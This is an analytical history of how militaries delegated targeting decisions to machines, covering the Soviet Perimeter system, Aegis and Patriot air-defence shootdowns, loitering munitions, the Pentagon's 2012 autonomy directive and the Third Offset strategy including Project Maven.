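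Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, would not pay for such a programme, and civilian advisers argued that the country needed only enough forces to defend itself. Russia faced the same problem after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Impact of the RMA on Russian Military Affairs*, a study of Russian military thought after the Gulf War, reports that Russia had the theory and could develop the weapons but could not afford to mass-produce them. It adds that this weakness might force the General Staff to rely more on nuclear weapons.

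### Perimeter and the bunker crew

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was a system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the Soviet leadership. Blair (1993) dates the design to the 1970s. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair identifies the launches as an exercise of the system. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, writes that Perimeter entered service in 1985.

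Most public descriptions are second-hand, and they disagree even on whether the crew's bunker was near Moscow or under the Urals. With help from HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a radio hobbyists' page, the likely sequence can be pieced together:

1. Someone in authority switches the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the ground shock, light and air pressure of nuclear explosions.
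3. If they find them, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links still work and there are no further signs of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers in the bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they fly.

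Daily Kos (2009), a political blog, describes the crew's part as a checklist. The three or four officers had to confirm that the switch was on, that they had lost contact with the leadership, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. The checklist left them little to judge, but an officer who distrusted the instruments could still refuse to act.

Blair wrote that the system allowed thousands of warheads to be launched automatically, which seems to leave out the crew. Danilevich's testimony is inconsistent. He first described a rocket that would signal the remaining weapons to launch after seismic sensors had registered a massive attack. When his interviewer pointed out that a person had to push a button in the equivalent American system, he seemed to agree that the Soviet one was similar. He then said that the General Staff had considered a fully automatic system and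 rejected it because it could start a war by accident. The blog also reports that planners drew up a version without a crew and dropped it as too risky. Most likely, a few officers still decided whether to launch the command rockets, and everything after that was automatic.

American anti-tank weapons do not explain Perimeter. Its designers began work before NATO adopted the follow-on forces attack concept, and a missile with a range of about 100 kilometres did not threaten leaders in Moscow. Portugalov warned about an automatic response only weeks after the 1984 test, but there is no evidence that he knew of the system.

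More accurate nuclear missiles are a better explanation, though incomplete. They put Soviet silos at risk, but Danilevich said a tenth of the Soviet arsenal would be enough for retaliation, and some missiles were on submarines and mobile launchers. The leaders who had to order retaliation were easier to destroy than the arsenal. The American Pershing II, a nuclear missile deployed in West Germany from late 1983, could reach vital Soviet targets in about six minutes by Danilevich's estimate, while Soviet missiles needed more than half an hour to reach the United States. The Pershing II arrived too late to inspire the design, but it gave Moscow a strong reason to finish it. Fear of decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership before it can respond, fits the evidence best.

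WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a more reassuring account that two Soviet specialists, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, gave to *Wired*. They said that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation was certain. Danilevich recalled that flocks of geese had caused false warnings, so leaders did need a reason to wait. The Soviets could have wanted Perimeter both for this purpose and because they feared decapitation, but people involved in such a system have an obvious interest in presenting it as a safety measure.

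Perimeter gave a machine part of the job of authorizing an attack, but planners had already programmed the targets into the missiles. The Soviet Union had nuclear parity by then, so the system was not a response to being outnumbered. Eisenhower's orders had let an American commander treat a complete loss of communication as a sign of attack. The Soviet designers automated the same inference, added seismic sensors to check it, and left the last step to a few officers underground.

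## Which self-targeting weapons were fielded and which were dropped, 1980 to 2012

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defences able to shoot at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. They found hardly any weapons that flew out and searched for targets on their own. The United States put one such missile into service in the 1980s, withdrew it in the 1990s and never deployed two others it developed. Defenders accepted machine targeting because a missile attack left them too little time to select targets themselves, and they kept it even after it killed friendly aircrew. Attackers seldom faced that time pressure because they could usually find a target first and then send an ordinary missile.

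### Many missiles and seconds of warning

The U.S. military began to automate its air defences after Japanese pilots crashed their aircraft into American ships off Okinawa in 1945. Fear of bombers carrying atomic weapons then sped up the work, according to CNAS (2021). Japan was much the weaker side by then, but the size of the American fleet did little to protect a single ship when several aircraft dived at it.

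Missiles left even less time to react. In 1988 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Navy had sent one of its most advanced cruisers to the Persian Gulf because Iran could launch a Silkworm anti-ship missile from its coast at a few minutes' notice. He said the missile would reach its target in seconds.

Suppose six missiles approach a ship at 300 metres a second and its radar detects them 20 kilometres away. The crew has 67 seconds. If a person needs 20 seconds to judge each missile and approve a shot, the crew can approve shots at only three before the others hit. A computer that checks all six against rules written beforehand does not have this limit, although the ship may still run short of interceptors.

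The main American systems for this work were Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles; Phalanx, a radar-aimed gun for missiles that get past the other defences; and Patriot, the Army's land-based missile battery. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that all three can select and engage targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot. People write the rules, watch the system and can halt it. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that the halt may come too late to prevent a mistaken shot, but it can prevent the next one. Because the operators are on the ship or beside the battery, they can also shut the system down by hand if the software fails.

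Strong militaries accepted this delegation as readily as weak ones, as would be expected if missile speed caused it. The 30 countries include the United States, Russia and China as well as Chile, Kuwait and New Zealand. Missiles could reach any of them quickly, but not all of them were outnumbered.

### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only when an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a person could influence the computer's choices.

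Patriot's engagement rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot operated lower, among airliners and friendly aircraft. Early studies found its rules too "brittle" for this, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

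From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which come in too fast for a person to manage each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came out of the war confident in it. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about overreliance on automation, but could not persuade the officials who developed the system and its training. Over the following years, the Army reduced Patriot crews' training and assigned less experienced people to them.

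### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airlines and the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew chose this target, not Aegis. Navy specialists examined the system's recordings for the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But early in the flight, an operator reported an F-14 after picking up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed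 the identification equipment at that area, and it did not follow the Airbus unless someone moved it by hand.

In the last minute or so, a sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console showed it climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress rejects information that does not fit what they expect. The officer advising Captain Will Rogers did not check the altitude on the console in front of him. Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision, and turned the firing key himself.

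The reviewing commanders disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. He also concluded that Iran bore the main responsibility, because it had started the gunfight and let an airliner fly into it.

Aegis had accurate data, but removing its crew would not necessarily have saved the Airbus. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The regional command had also told ships to label everything that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A computer ordered to shoot at any such aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have fired on the Airbus too, even with the correct altitude.

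The displays did contribute, because the large screens that Rogers watched could not show altitude as it changed, so he depended on what others told him. Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Pentagon announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, and disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Pentagon did not take tasks away from the computer, which had not made the error.

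### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer wrongly classified a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw it on their screen coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the many causes found by the British board of inquiry. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types worldwide and was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. A narrower description based on Iraq's actual weapons would have been safer. The aircraft's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. A second identification signal, which all coalition aircraft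 used, might have helped, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through another battery. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators put more weight on the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the battery's crew had followed the rules.

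The board thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The board said the crew had about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as less than ten seconds. In a minute the crew could have asked the neighbouring battery what else was in the sky, but in ten seconds it could do little more than decide whether to trust the computer.

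Commanders then left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched them back. Soon afterwards, interference between radars created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would then fire at once. The battery fired an interceptor, which switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby U.S. Navy F/A-18. The pilot was the third airman killed by Patriot in the war.

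An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Software, training and trust

Both shootdowns followed from a mismatch between how crews operated Patriot and what was in the air. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

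When friendly sorties far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots. If the system misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile once in 20,000 sorties, it would do so about twice in 41,000. Patriot would then fire at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, which is what happened. Engineers had designed automatic mode for an attack with hundreds of enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft, where the same error rate would have produced a very small share of the shots.

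The Army had reason to expect the mistakes, because a series of tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers had not fully corrected the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question" in Patriot units and training that consisted largely of rote drills. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

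The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded to the second shootdown by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile, so the order nearly removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles arrived, so the order was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

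The Army later revised the software and tried out a coordination centre for the battalion command post. If the centre worked, it would take over firing decisions from two people in a van. In an operational test of both changes, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and Hawley found their training inadequate. By 2017 the Army had increased oversight of firing decisions and was teaching operators to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley still considered the training too short. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within seconds, so a poorly trained crew leaves the system "de facto" fully automated, whatever the rules require.

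Nobody proposed giving up automatic missile defence. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's record against missiles a substantial success, saying that eight of the nine engagements had succeeded and the ninth probably had too. It recommended more operator control, but it also expected future wars to be harder, with aircraft and missiles attacking together. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack.

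### Weapons that went looking for a target

A homing missile can also pick out its target after launch, but it usually has so little time that someone must already know where the target is. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot who fires it where there is no radar wastes it. Israel's Harpy can fly a search pattern for more than two and a half hours, and it dives into a radar when one switches on. The person who launches a Harpy chooses an area and a kind of target, but the weapon selects the particular radar, which may have been silent or somewhere else at launch.

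Such weapons are called loitering munitions. The United States worked on at least three.

| Weapon | Country | What it searched for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile | United States | Ships | In service in the 1980s; withdrawn in the 1990s |
| Tacit Rainbow | United States | Radars | Never deployed |
| LOCAAS | United States | Tanks | Never deployed |
| Harpy | Israel | Radars | In service; sold to Turkey, South Korea, India and China |

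Scharre and Horowitz give no reasons for the American decisions, so the reasons have to be inferred from each weapon's purpose. The anti-ship Tomahawk shared little but its name with the better-known land-attack version. Ships at sea have no woods or buildings to hide them, but other ships may be nearby. In the Gulf in 1988, Iranian gunboats moved among Pakistani and Danish merchant vessels, and a missile searching for targets there would have had to tell them apart.

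LOCAAS had to recognize tanks on land, which the automatic recognition programmes of the 1980s had failed to do. The Army's programme for the Brilliant Anti-Tank munition, which also searched for tanks, ended in 2003 after technical problems. LOCAAS may well have had the same difficulties, but its fate alone does not prove that it did.

Radars are easier to find because their transmissions reveal their location. This helps explain why Harpy was the only loitering munition Scharre and Horowitz could find in operation in 2015, but not why the United States abandoned Tacit Rainbow, which also targeted radars.

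Of these weapons, Harpy best supports the idea that the weaker side automates first. Israel is a small country, and Soviet-built air defences had inflicted heavy losses on it in 1973, so it had good reason to want a weapon that could wait for their radars to switch on. But Harpy's customers included India and China, which have two of the largest armies in the world, and China reportedly later copied it. The American missile also fits the idea badly, because the U.S. Navy bought it to search for ships even though the Soviet fleet was the weaker one.

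An encapsulated torpedo mine is a sea mine that responds to a passing ship by releasing a torpedo, which then chases a target. The United States retired its mines of this type, while Russia and China kept theirs. Scharre and Horowitz argue that these mines are closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines because they can pursue a ship that nobody has selected.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon had no general policy on self-targeting weapons until 21 November 2012, when Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09. It was the first such policy by any country, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013).

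The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguished autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in the same way as the 2023 version. A weapon is autonomous if it selects its own targets, even under supervision, and semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage" those that a person has selected. The word "intended" matters for missiles that find their target after launch, which count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. The same missile could therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how a crew fires it.

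The 2012 version already required "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its glossary did not define "appropriate". Air defence units had long worked under a similar requirement for "positive human control". In Hawley's experience, this could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

The approval a weapon needed depended on how the military meant to use it.

| Weapon and use | Approval needed under the 2012 directive |
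|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, lethal or not | Ordinary procurement process |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a crewed base or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, without selecting people as targets | Ordinary procurement process |
| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming | Ordinary procurement process |
| Any other autonomous weapon, such as a missile that searches for tanks | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding |

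The officials were the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before development, they had to check that the design allowed for human judgment and respected the commander's time limits. They also needed a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy trying to interfere. Before fielding, they had to confirm that the weapon had met these standards and that its operators had adequate training. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive every requirement except the legal review.

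The directive also barred semi-autonomous weapons on crewless vehicles and aircraft from selecting new targets by themselves if the communications link failed. This ruled out the easiest response to jamming unless the senior officials approved it.

The directive did not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, weapons that an operator steers by hand, or mines. On a literal reading, the exclusion for mines would cover a mine that releases a homing torpedo.

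The policy did not ban these weapons. A military service that wanted a missile like the old ship-hunting Tomahawk could ask for permission and get it if it met the conditions. Campaigners at first misread this. Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* described the policy as requiring a human always to be "in-the-loop" and as generally limiting fully autonomous weapons to non-lethal force, unless officials granted a waiver. The mistake is understandable, because non-lethal force was the only use for which an autonomous weapon without a supervisor could skip the senior review. But lethal weapons could still be approved through that review. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, came closer, reading the directive as a presumption that the United States would develop and use these weapons under certain guidelines.

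Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the directive, as CNAS notes in its introduction to his commentary on the 2023 version that replaced it (Scharre 2023). His 2015 survey with Horowitz uses definitions close to the Pentagon's, so it is not an independent check on the directive's distinctions.

### Did militaries hold back on principle?

There is some evidence that principle influenced which weapons were fielded. The defensive systems that Scharre and Horowitz counted attack objects rather than people, except for a South Korean sentry robot whose need for human approval is disputed. The directive made the same distinction when it exempted defensive weapons from senior review. The distinction is less clear in practice because objects can have people inside them, as the Tornado did with its crew of two.

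The directive cannot explain the American withdrawals, because the ship-hunting missile had left service more than a decade earlier. The U.S. Navy had chosen to buy that missile, which does not suggest a settled objection to letting machines select targets. In 1984 the Army told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous cases badly, and it dropped the restriction when ballistic missiles made the mode useful. Most of the directive is also about preventing failures, which it defines broadly enough to include jamming, decoys and human error.

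Unreliability is a better explanation but also an incomplete one, because Patriot was unreliable, killed three allied airmen and stayed in service. It protected troops from missiles that nothing else nearby could stop, so the Army tried to repair it. By contrast, a missile that searched for ships or tanks did a job that crews could do in other ways, especially in the 1990s, when the Soviet fleet and tank armies no longer threatened the United States. The date of the Tomahawk's withdrawal fits this explanation and a shrinking budget equally well.

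Moral objections are also hard to distinguish from doubts about reliability. An officer who has to answer for what a missile hits may refuse to launch it without knowing the target out of ordinary caution, even if an outsider sees a moral stand. The clearest evidence of a moral objection would be commanders refusing a search weapon that worked and that they needed, but none of these four is known to be such a case. If the Americans held back because they lacked a strong rival, their interest should have revived when the Pentagon began to worry about one again.

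## The Third Offset, 2014 to 2018

American interest in autonomous machines revived when the Pentagon again faced strong rivals. The Third Offset was the first of the three offset strategies to centre on autonomy. But its planners worried less about an enemy's greater numbers than about enemy weapons that had become nearly as good as American ones. They also wanted most of the new machines to help people choose targets rather than choose them on their own.

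### What had changed by 2014

Robert Work, a retired Marine artillery officer, became deputy secretary of defense in May 2014. According to Gentile and colleagues, he took the idea of a third offset from an online video in which Paul Kaminski, who had helped develop stealth aircraft, explained how the United States had twice used technology to offset Soviet strength. In November, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an innovation programme that he expected to grow into a third offset strategy. Hagel argued that China and Russia had spent heavily on modern weapons while American forces were fighting insurgents, but he did not say which technology would restore the American lead.

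That lead was in guided weapons and in the battle networks of linked sensors, command posts and launchers that the Second Offset had produced. Work described the problem in a December 2015 speech, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*. The United States had dominated this kind of warfare for 25 years, he said, but two large states were now spending heavily to reach "rough guided munitions parity". American ships and aircraft would have to cross an ocean towards an enemy that could match the range, accuracy and number of their missiles. They would then have to fight equally advanced forces under jamming and cyberattack.

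Work thought the fighting in eastern Ukraine previewed such a war. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that they came under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of turning on a radio. Russian jamming brought down Ukrainian drones and kept shells with electronic fuses from exploding.

Gentile and colleagues report American planners' belief in near parity without checking it against intelligence assessments. That belief is what matters for explaining why the planners turned to autonomy.

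### A rival that was not simply larger

The Third Offset gives little support to the argument that being outnumbered leads militaries to delegate targeting. By that argument, autonomy should have been most prominent when the United States felt most outnumbered, but it became the central theme of the one offset that, as Gentile and colleagues found, did not aim to cancel an enemy's greater numbers.

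A looser argument, that any search for a military edge leads to autonomy, fits the evidence better but is harder to test. A military that wants a new edge will tend to look at whichever technology is improving fastest, and in 2014 that was AI. Work said that commercial companies were driving the progress and that it would be available to everybody, so availability could explain his choice just as well as the search for an edge.

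The part of the plan that dealt most directly with numbers was mainly about ammunition, because China had more guided missiles and could fire them in large salvos. Defense News reported that Work, in a London speech in September 2015, called for cheaper ways to break up a missile attack, including lasers, rail-guns and very fast shells fired from ordinary guns.

### The Defense Science Board's study

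In January 2015, in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, Work listed promising technologies, including undersea drones, sea mines, new aircraft engines, rail-guns and lasers. His list did not include AI. By December he was presenting AI and autonomy as the technologies that would make the whole strategy possible.

In between, the Defense Science Board had finished gathering evidence for a study of autonomy. Gentile and colleagues write that the study convinced Work that autonomy would be a key part of an offset, if not the key part. He was probably already inclined to think so, because in January 2014, before he returned to the Pentagon, he and Shawn Brimley had published a report on preparing for war "in the Robotic Age".

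Defense Science Board (2016) defines autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to someone or something that may act "within specific boundaries". To count as autonomous, a machine must work out possible courses of action and choose among them; one that follows fixed rules is only automated. The Pentagon's weapons directive instead bases its definition on whether a weapon selects its own targets. Software that plans deliveries could be autonomous in the board's sense, while a gun that fires at every fast incoming object might not be. An offset strategy could therefore rely on autonomy without delegating targeting to machines.

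The board named six problems that autonomy could ease:

- decisions that have to be made quickly
- large or very varied amounts of data
- unreliable communications
- complicated coordination
- danger to people
- missions that last a long time

The list does not include being outnumbered. The board did propose research on swarms of cheap machines, but as a way for the United States to field large numbers of its own.

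The board believed that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, though it admitted that this was hard to quantify. It was more cautious about the technology, saying that machines could already recognize objects but that understanding a whole scene and exercising judgment might be possible only in the long term. If so, a machine might recognize a lorry without understanding that the people around it were refugees, which is a good reason to leave authorization to a person.

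Only one of the study's 28 recommendations dealt specifically with a machine making a deadly decision, according to Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War*. It concerned a minefield that large undersea drones would lay by releasing smaller ones. The board imagined the minefield blockading an area of sea and distinguishing fishing boats from warships. It would have selected its own targets, much as the anti-tank mine ERAM would have done in the 1980s. Directive 3000.09 did not apply to mines, so the most autonomous weapon in the study might have avoided the directive's senior review.

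### Five planned uses

Robert Work divided the Third Offset into five technical "building blocks". His examples give a fair idea of which targeting steps machines would take over in each, though he did not specify them.

| Building block | Work's examples | Steps passed to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Learning systems | Software that picks out satellite data for analysts; missile and cyber defence | Detection and some identification; in missile defence, every step within rules set beforehand |
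| Human-machine collaboration | The F-35 pilot's helmet, which combines data from all around the aircraft | Detection and some identification |
| Assisted human operations | Wearable electronics and displays for infantry | Little beyond detection |
| Human-machine combat teaming | A helicopter crew working with a drone; one commander directing a swarm | Detection and movement; selection possible in a swarm |
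| Networked weapons | A bomb that works without satellite navigation; missiles that share what they detect | Carrying out the attack; possibly selection within a group |

Some of the learning systems were meant to help with jamming rather than shooting. When an American electronic-warfare aircraft detected an unfamiliar signal, its crew used to bring back a description, and engineers later worked out a response. Two DARPA programmes aimed to have a computer work out the response during the flight.

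Work's favourite argument for human-machine collaboration came from chess. In 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers had won a tournament against grandmasters and machines. In London he claimed that a person and a machine working together beat either one alone 70 percent of the time. Chess is weak evidence for how such teams would perform in battle, because the person adds something only when the machine makes mistakes that the person can spot in time. That can be hard, as it was for the Patriot crews in 2003.

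For combat teaming, Work wanted one commander to direct a whole swarm of drones, whereas each existing drone needed several operators. This would greatly reduce the human attention each drone required, but Work did not say whether the commander or the drones would choose what to attack.

Work's example of a networked weapon was a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of warships. One flies high, watches how the ships defend themselves and reports anything new. A computer on the network suggests a response, and the commander decides whether to change the software of the next seven missiles. A person chooses the group of ships and approves each change in tactics, but the missiles may select which ship each one hits. Work first called such weapons "semi-autonomous", then called them "autonomous" when he summed up a few minutes later.

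### Work's rule and its exceptions

Work told the same audience that only humans should decide when to use lethal force. In March 2016 he said, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a ..." according to the Daily Herald. He said the only exceptions would be for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. That October he told the New York Times that in decisions over life and death "there will always be a man in the loop", according to Robohub's *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (2016).

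In the December speech Work had also made an exception for air defence. He cited Israel's Iron Dome, whose computer calculates where each incoming rocket will land and selects which ones to shoot at, leaving out those that will fall on empty ground.

The exceptions for cyber and electronic warfare barely weaken the rule, because jamming a radar does not usually kill anyone. Air defence weakens it more. Iron Dome shoots at uncrewed rockets, but a Patriot battery in automatic mode killed an American pilot in 2003, and the United States still had Patriot in service when Work promised that there would always be a man in the loop. He may have meant only deliberate attacks on people, in which case the promise was narrower than it sounded.

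An exception for speed can also cover more cases without any change of policy, because the enemy partly determines how fast a battle moves. Robert Work said that the time for air defence was steadily shrinking, and he expected hypersonic missiles and weapons that strike at the speed of light. But he limited the exception to forces under attack. A missile's search of a valley for tanks is rarely that urgent, so such offensive weapons would have stayed under the rule.

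A greater weakness was that the Pentagon did not have to follow the rule. Directive 3000.09 did not forbid lethal autonomous weapons, and Work, as deputy secretary, could waive most of their review in an urgent case. He was therefore largely describing how he would use his own discretion, and a successor could decide differently.

Work also left open the possibility that he would change his mind. *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), an AFP report on the same March event, quotes him as saying that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how best to compete. The pressure he described came from a rival's machines, regardless of the size of its army, as in a Red Queen race, where each side must keep advancing to avoid falling behind.

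In August 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its enemies did not (Hurst 2016, *Should US Unleash War Robots?*). He also thought Work might be too optimistic in expecting people working with machines to beat unsupervised robots. Army leaders objected that robots without human control would shoot civilians. Within months of Work stating the rule on human control, the Pentagon's civilian leaders and its generals were openly disagreeing about it.

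### Why Work expected rivals to delegate more

Robert Work expected authoritarian governments to prefer full automation because they do not trust their own people. A machine that acts by itself needs no initiative from junior officers and keeps power in the hands of a few leaders. Work thought the United States would do better by relying on young soldiers who had grown up with computers in a democracy.

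As evidence, Work said the Soviet Union had meant its reconnaissance-strike complex to be "completely automated". Soviet manuals do not support this, because they left the choice of targets to commanders. Work's point about distrust of subordinates was better supported, but a general who wants central control can also insist on approving every attack, which would mean delegating less to machines.

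His other evidence was a statement by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, that Russia might soon create an entirely robotic unit able to operate independently. The unit did not yet exist, and American planners in 2015 may have been making the same mistake as the Soviet officers who thought in 1985 that Assault Breaker was nearly ready for use.

Work's view of the human role may also have been shifting. In 2015 he said he needed no persuading that war was primarily a human endeavour. By May 2017 he was "starting to believe very, very deeply" that AI would change the nature of war, not just how people fight it (Breaking Defense, 2017).

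### What the Pentagon had built by 2018

In 2015 Work told his audience to expect perhaps $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations. He did not ask for a large weapons programme. According to Gentile and colleagues, he had learned from the 1970s that small successes win over the military services better than orders do. The services feared that paying for new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships.

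The best-known results were mostly machines for surveillance. In one demonstration, about a hundred tiny Perdix drones flew together and practised reconnaissance, though Hasik notes that they might eventually do something more lethal. Sea Hunter, a prototype uncrewed boat, was meant to follow submarines. A Pentagon office that worked with technology start-ups paid five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop a pair of small drones for the Navy's SEAL commandos. One blew open a door, and the other flew in, mapped the room and showed where the people were, but the commandos still had to decide whom to shoot.

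Project Maven became the most important of these efforts. Robert Work set it up in April 2017 to sort video from surveillance drones, which were recording far more than analysts could watch. Its software processed the footage quickly to support operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. It took over part of detection and identification in the five-step targeting process.

Maven fits the idea that militaries automate when they run short of human attention, but not the idea that a larger enemy causes the shortage. The analysts had too much work mainly because of their own side's cameras, and the Islamic State was far weaker than the United States. In December 2016, Work said that deterring Russia and China was the entire focus of the Third Offset (Pellerin, 2016, *Offset strategy depends on deterring great powers, Work says*). But Maven, the strategy's best-known product, was first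 used in the war against the Islamic State.

Maven also showed how much the Pentagon had come to depend on commercial companies. Google worked on the project until some of its employees protested against taking part in the "business of war", after which the company was reluctant to continue. Gentile and colleagues call this a setback for the plan to rely on civilian firms. The Pentagon lost a major supplier over moral objections, even though the software only sorted images. Such objections are hard to find in the records of the anti-tank weapons of the 1980s. Maven continued, and American forces were still using it in the 2026 war in Iran.

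### The case against the Third Offset

Hasik's main objection was that AI might not remain an American advantage. He thought companies such as Alphabet or Ford, which had more to gain, might well build a reliable self-driving truck before any defence contractor did. Matt Turpin, one of the officials whom Gentile and colleagues interviewed, illustrated the loss of control over such technology with Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear from the 1980s. The United States had once blocked its export to the Soviet Union because of its electronics. By the mid-2010s, Turpin said, China would be supplying those parts.

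Work largely agreed. He told his audience not to count on a lasting advantage and said he did not mind rivals copying the United States as long as it stayed ahead. The disagreement is about whether a lead of a few years is worth building a strategy on. It may be if the United States can keep renewing that lead, but doing so looks more like continuous modernization than an offset.

Hasik also suggested that China might benefit more. Smarter precision weapons are most dangerous to forces that gather in one place, and American expeditions depend on ports, air bases, aircraft carriers and large stockpiles. If both sides had such weapons, the side fighting near home would have less to lose. Hasik also cited Benjamin Jensen of the Marine Corps University, who worried that faster decisions could make a surprise first strike more likely to succeed and so make both sides more nervous in a crisis.

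Jensen also complained that the Pentagon spent its time choosing technologies without an idea of how to fight with them. Work resented this kind of criticism, and said in 2016 that it drove him "crazy" when people reduced the Third Offset to AI and autonomy. Hasik was not convinced, because Work's speech in Brussels that April had been almost entirely about those subjects. Many Pentagon officials also had doubts, having heard similar promises in the 1990s under names such as "Transformation".

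### The defenders' reply

Gentile and colleagues argue that the main result of the Third Offset was a change in strategy. By 2018 it had not produced weapons that offset Chinese or Russian strength. In 2014 the White House still avoided calling China a competitor, but the 2018 National Defense Strategy named competition between states as the main concern of American security, ahead of terrorism, and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official responsible for strategy at the time, said the department could not have had the 2018 document without the Third Offset.

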